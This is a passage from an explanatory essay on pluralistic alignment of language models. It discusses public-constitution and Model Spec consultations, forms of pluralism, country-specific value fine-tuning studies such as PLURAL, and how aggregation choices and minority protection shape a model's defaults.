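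People who talked to both models hardly noticed a difference in helpfulness. The gap on harm was 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, so raters would choose one model over the other about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues label this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model was less harmful.

Only the constitution differed between the two models, so the experiment supports the claim that it caused the difference in their behaviour. But the two constitutions differed in style as well as values. Anthropic's repeated some ideas (the word "harmless" appears six times), while the researchers had removed repetition from the public's. A model trained on six warnings about harm may refuse more often than a model trained on one, whoever wrote them. Training a third model on Anthropic's ideas, rewritten in the style of the public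 constitution, would show how much of the effect came from the wording.

The public also voted for a principle favoring the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic", but did not define neutrality. What counted as neutral therefore depended on the model that compared the answers.

### OpenAI's consultation

In 2025, OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries about its Model Spec (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025). A third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English. Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to between five and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained the ranking.

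OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The company acknowledges that GPT-5 had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from participants sharing the preferences of OpenAI's earlier annotators, rather than from the Spec itself.

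Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. They weighed what participants wanted against safety policy, changes already under way and risks that the data could not reveal. The reported outcomes include these:

| Participants' preference | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content aimed at a broad audience | Adopted | It clarified an existing principle |
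| More political content tailored to particular people | Refused | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Need for more research and safeguards |

(OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), two summaries of the project, list these decisions.)

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that the Spec of 12 September 2025 included improvements based on the consultation. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) permits a persuasive speech for any candidate but still forbids a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. It also restricts erotica but says OpenAI is exploring how to allow it for adults.

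In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same criticism of earlier participatory projects, whose contributors gave their views but could not influence the final model. OpenAI did not take its proposed changes back to the participants, and it lists legitimacy among its concerns. The reviewers' caution is partly justified, though, because someone has to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a million tailored messages, and a person ranking four answers to one prompt has little reason to do so.

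The consultation is weaker evidence about models than the Anthropic experiment, because changing a document is only a first step towards changing an assistant. *SpecEval* (2025) audited how well models follow their makers' published rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on avoiding political manipulation, a subject on which participants in the consultation disagreed with the Spec.

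### Three forms of pluralism

Both projects aimed for a single set of defaults that most people could accept. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three other goals a developer might have for a model that serves people with different values: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.

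| Form | Example question | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Should the country admit fewer immigrants? | Sets out the range of reasonable answers in one reply |
| Steerable | What would a strict libertarian think of a sugar tax? | Answers faithfully from the chosen viewpoint |
| Distributional | Which matters more, a good democracy or a strong economy? | Gives each answer as often as people in the chosen population do |

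In the Pew survey, 41% of Americans chose the economy. A distributional model of American opinion would therefore choose it in about 41 of every 100 conversations, and each user would still get a one-sided reply. Such a model is useful for simulating a survey but a poor choice for an assistant that should be fair in each conversation.

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) describes an earlier method, Modular Pluralism, that is meant to cover all three kinds of pluralism. A main model works with several smaller models that represent different communities. For Overton pluralism, the main model summarises their answers. For steerable pluralism, it selects the most suitable community's model and bases its reply on that model's answer. For distributional pluralism, the system combines the probabilities that the community models assign to each possible next piece of text.

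Developers can also train models directly for these forms of pluralism. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) found that reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for answers that matched known labels, worked better than training it to imitate examples. On one dataset, a Llama model trained with reinforcement learning matched the accuracy of other fine-tuning methods with only 10 to 20% of the training examples.

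Distributional pluralism is the hardest kind to achieve with ordinary preference optimization, which can turn a modest majority among raters into nearly all of a model's answers. Even if a developer recruited a perfectly representative sample of the public, optimization could still remove minority views.

### Training on one country's values

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried to steer models towards the values of particular countries. They drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which has interviewed nationally representative samples in 92. Language models turned each respondent's answers into everyday dilemmas with two replies, one that fitted the person's stated values and one that did not. For a respondent who put family far above work, for example, the dilemma might involve a user deciding whether to move abroad for a promotion.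 This produced about 500,000 comparisons without any new annotators.

The team then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the comparisons from each of five countries. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, an older study of managers in 62 societies, and had GPT-5 Mini score the answers on nine cultural dimensions. Training reduced the average distance from a country's GLOBE profile by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by 1.4 to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant.

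GPT-5 Mini had also written some of the training data, so the judgements of 176 people from India, Brazil and Japan are a useful check. They compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the probability that they chose the PLURAL model's answer:

| Compared with | India | Japan | Brazil | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unmodified Llama | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
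| Llama trained on Community Alignment | 0.62 | not tested | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The results for Brazil were not statistically significant, and neither was the overall result against Community Alignment.

The researchers asked evaluators which answer was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, so these figures do not show which answers people liked. An Indian who disagrees with most Indians could choose the PLURAL answer as typical without liking it. The researchers also picked the 36 dilemmas on which GPT-5 Mini had scored the two models furthest apart, so people would probably have found it harder to tell the models apart on an average question.

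The best evidence that the respondents' values mattered comes from a control for India. The team made a second dataset of the same size in the same way, but replaced the survey answers with invented personas. Training on it reduced the distance from India's profile by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the survey-based data. So more than half of the improvement, but not all of it, depended on Indians' survey answers.

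The trained models differed from one another much less than the countries did, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the five national profiles. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 30%. Some of what made the Indian model seem more Indian may therefore be a shift that all five models shared. Asking Indians to choose between the model trained on Indian data and the one trained on Japanese data would be a stricter test than comparing either with the original Llama.

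### What Community Alignment added

Community Alignment, the public dataset that followed the survey of 15,000 people, contains 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries. Agarwal and colleagues used it as an alternative source of training data. Training Llama on it moved the model moderately closer to India's profile but not to Brazil's, even though the Brazilian portion had more examples than the Indian portion.

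This does not make the dataset a failure, because its annotators chose the answers they preferred, which may not be typical of their country. The survey had also found that people's choices varied widely within countries and in similar ways across them. Training on all the annotators in Brazil at once averages their preferences, and the result may suit few of them particularly well and have little to do with a national profile based on managers.

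Zhang and colleagues showed why recruiting different annotators may not be enough. Using prompts from PRISM, they tried four methods of moving models towards traditional, secular, survival or self-expression values. All four worked poorly when annotators chose among ordinary model answers, which rarely express traditional or survival values, even when the answers came from 21 different models. The methods worked substantially better when annotators chose among answers from a single model that had been instructed to represent diverse values.

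### Who designs the consultation

A company that consults the public still decides whom to invite, what to ask and how to combine the replies. Anthropic's experiment involved only Americans. Its researchers wrote the first statements, removed others and reworded those that remained as instructions for a model. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles. OpenAI chose the prompts. The PLURAL team discarded 18 of the survey's 59 groups of questions because those 18 did not concern what people ought to do.

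How replies are combined can matter as much as who gives them. In the study by Ali and colleagues, the treatment of disagreement changed toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Under group-aware consensus, a statement's score also depends on the number of opinion groups. A statement with 85% support in each of two groups scores 0.72. If the same people formed four groups, each with 85% support, it would score 0.52 and could fall below a statement with uneven support.

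Huang and colleagues list these choices and answer the objection with an argument from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. He argues that nobody has to find the true moral theory before training a model, because people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure. Each participant in the experiment had the same chance to propose and vote. The team also published the votes, so critics can apply a different cut-off and see which principles change. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the public can read and debate a written constitution much more easily than thousands of choices by crowdworkers.

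The reply is good but incomplete. It makes the company's influence visible without removing it, and a fair vote among Americans has no obvious authority over a user in Kenya.

### Minorities within the group

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also objects that a public constitution involves a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants choose govern everyone. Group-aware consensus was meant to prevent this, and it protects a minority that votes differently enough to form its own group. It does much less for a minority spread across the groups. If a religious community made up 10% of each of two groups and all its members opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) and easily enter the constitution.

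Models trained on national averages have the same weakness. A model that defaults to typical Indian values may suit a Christian in Kerala or an atheist in Mumbai less well than the original model did. Agarwal and colleagues accept that such a model risks stereotyping its users, but point out that ignoring national tendencies also hides real differences. Their dataset keeps each respondent's profile, so other developers can train models on data from smaller groups.

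*CommunityBench* (2026) proposes modeling communities as a middle ground between one standard for everybody and a separate model of each person. It treats an individual as belonging to several communities, such as nurses, parents and Catholics. This reduces the problem of imposing a single standard, but every community has its own dissenters. The benchmark also draws mainly on Reddit, where people choose their own forums, and those who never post there have no community for the model to learn from.

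### Local values and a common standard

Adapting to each group can also mean giving up standards that a developer would want everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately kept their respondents' values, so if a respondent thought bribery justifiable or wanted men to have more right to jobs than women, the training data favoured those answers. Their models changed little on gender equality, possibly because Llama's earlier safety training limited the change. The researchers leave open whether closer agreement would have represented respondents faithfully or reproduced a harmful bias. Anyone who thinks neutrality is relative to a group has to answer that question, or accept that women in some countries should get worse advice about their rights than women elsewhere.

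OpenAI suggests that future models could have several sets of defaults, each reflecting a different perspective, within boundaries that apply to all of them. Those boundaries would still depend on somebody's values, but people need to agree on much less to accept a rule against helping with violence than to accept a view on immigration.

A developer could also use one procedure across countries and let the answers differ, for example by applying Stray's test to the sides in each country's own disputes. The answers about abortion in Brazil and Japan might then have little in common, although both had passed the same test.

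Developers can also require local versions to follow a common honesty rule. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec allows its models to follow local laws that restrict what they may say, but requires each affected reply to state what kind of information is missing and why. In a country that bans criticism of its king, a model could leave out the criticism but would have to tell the user that the law was the reason.
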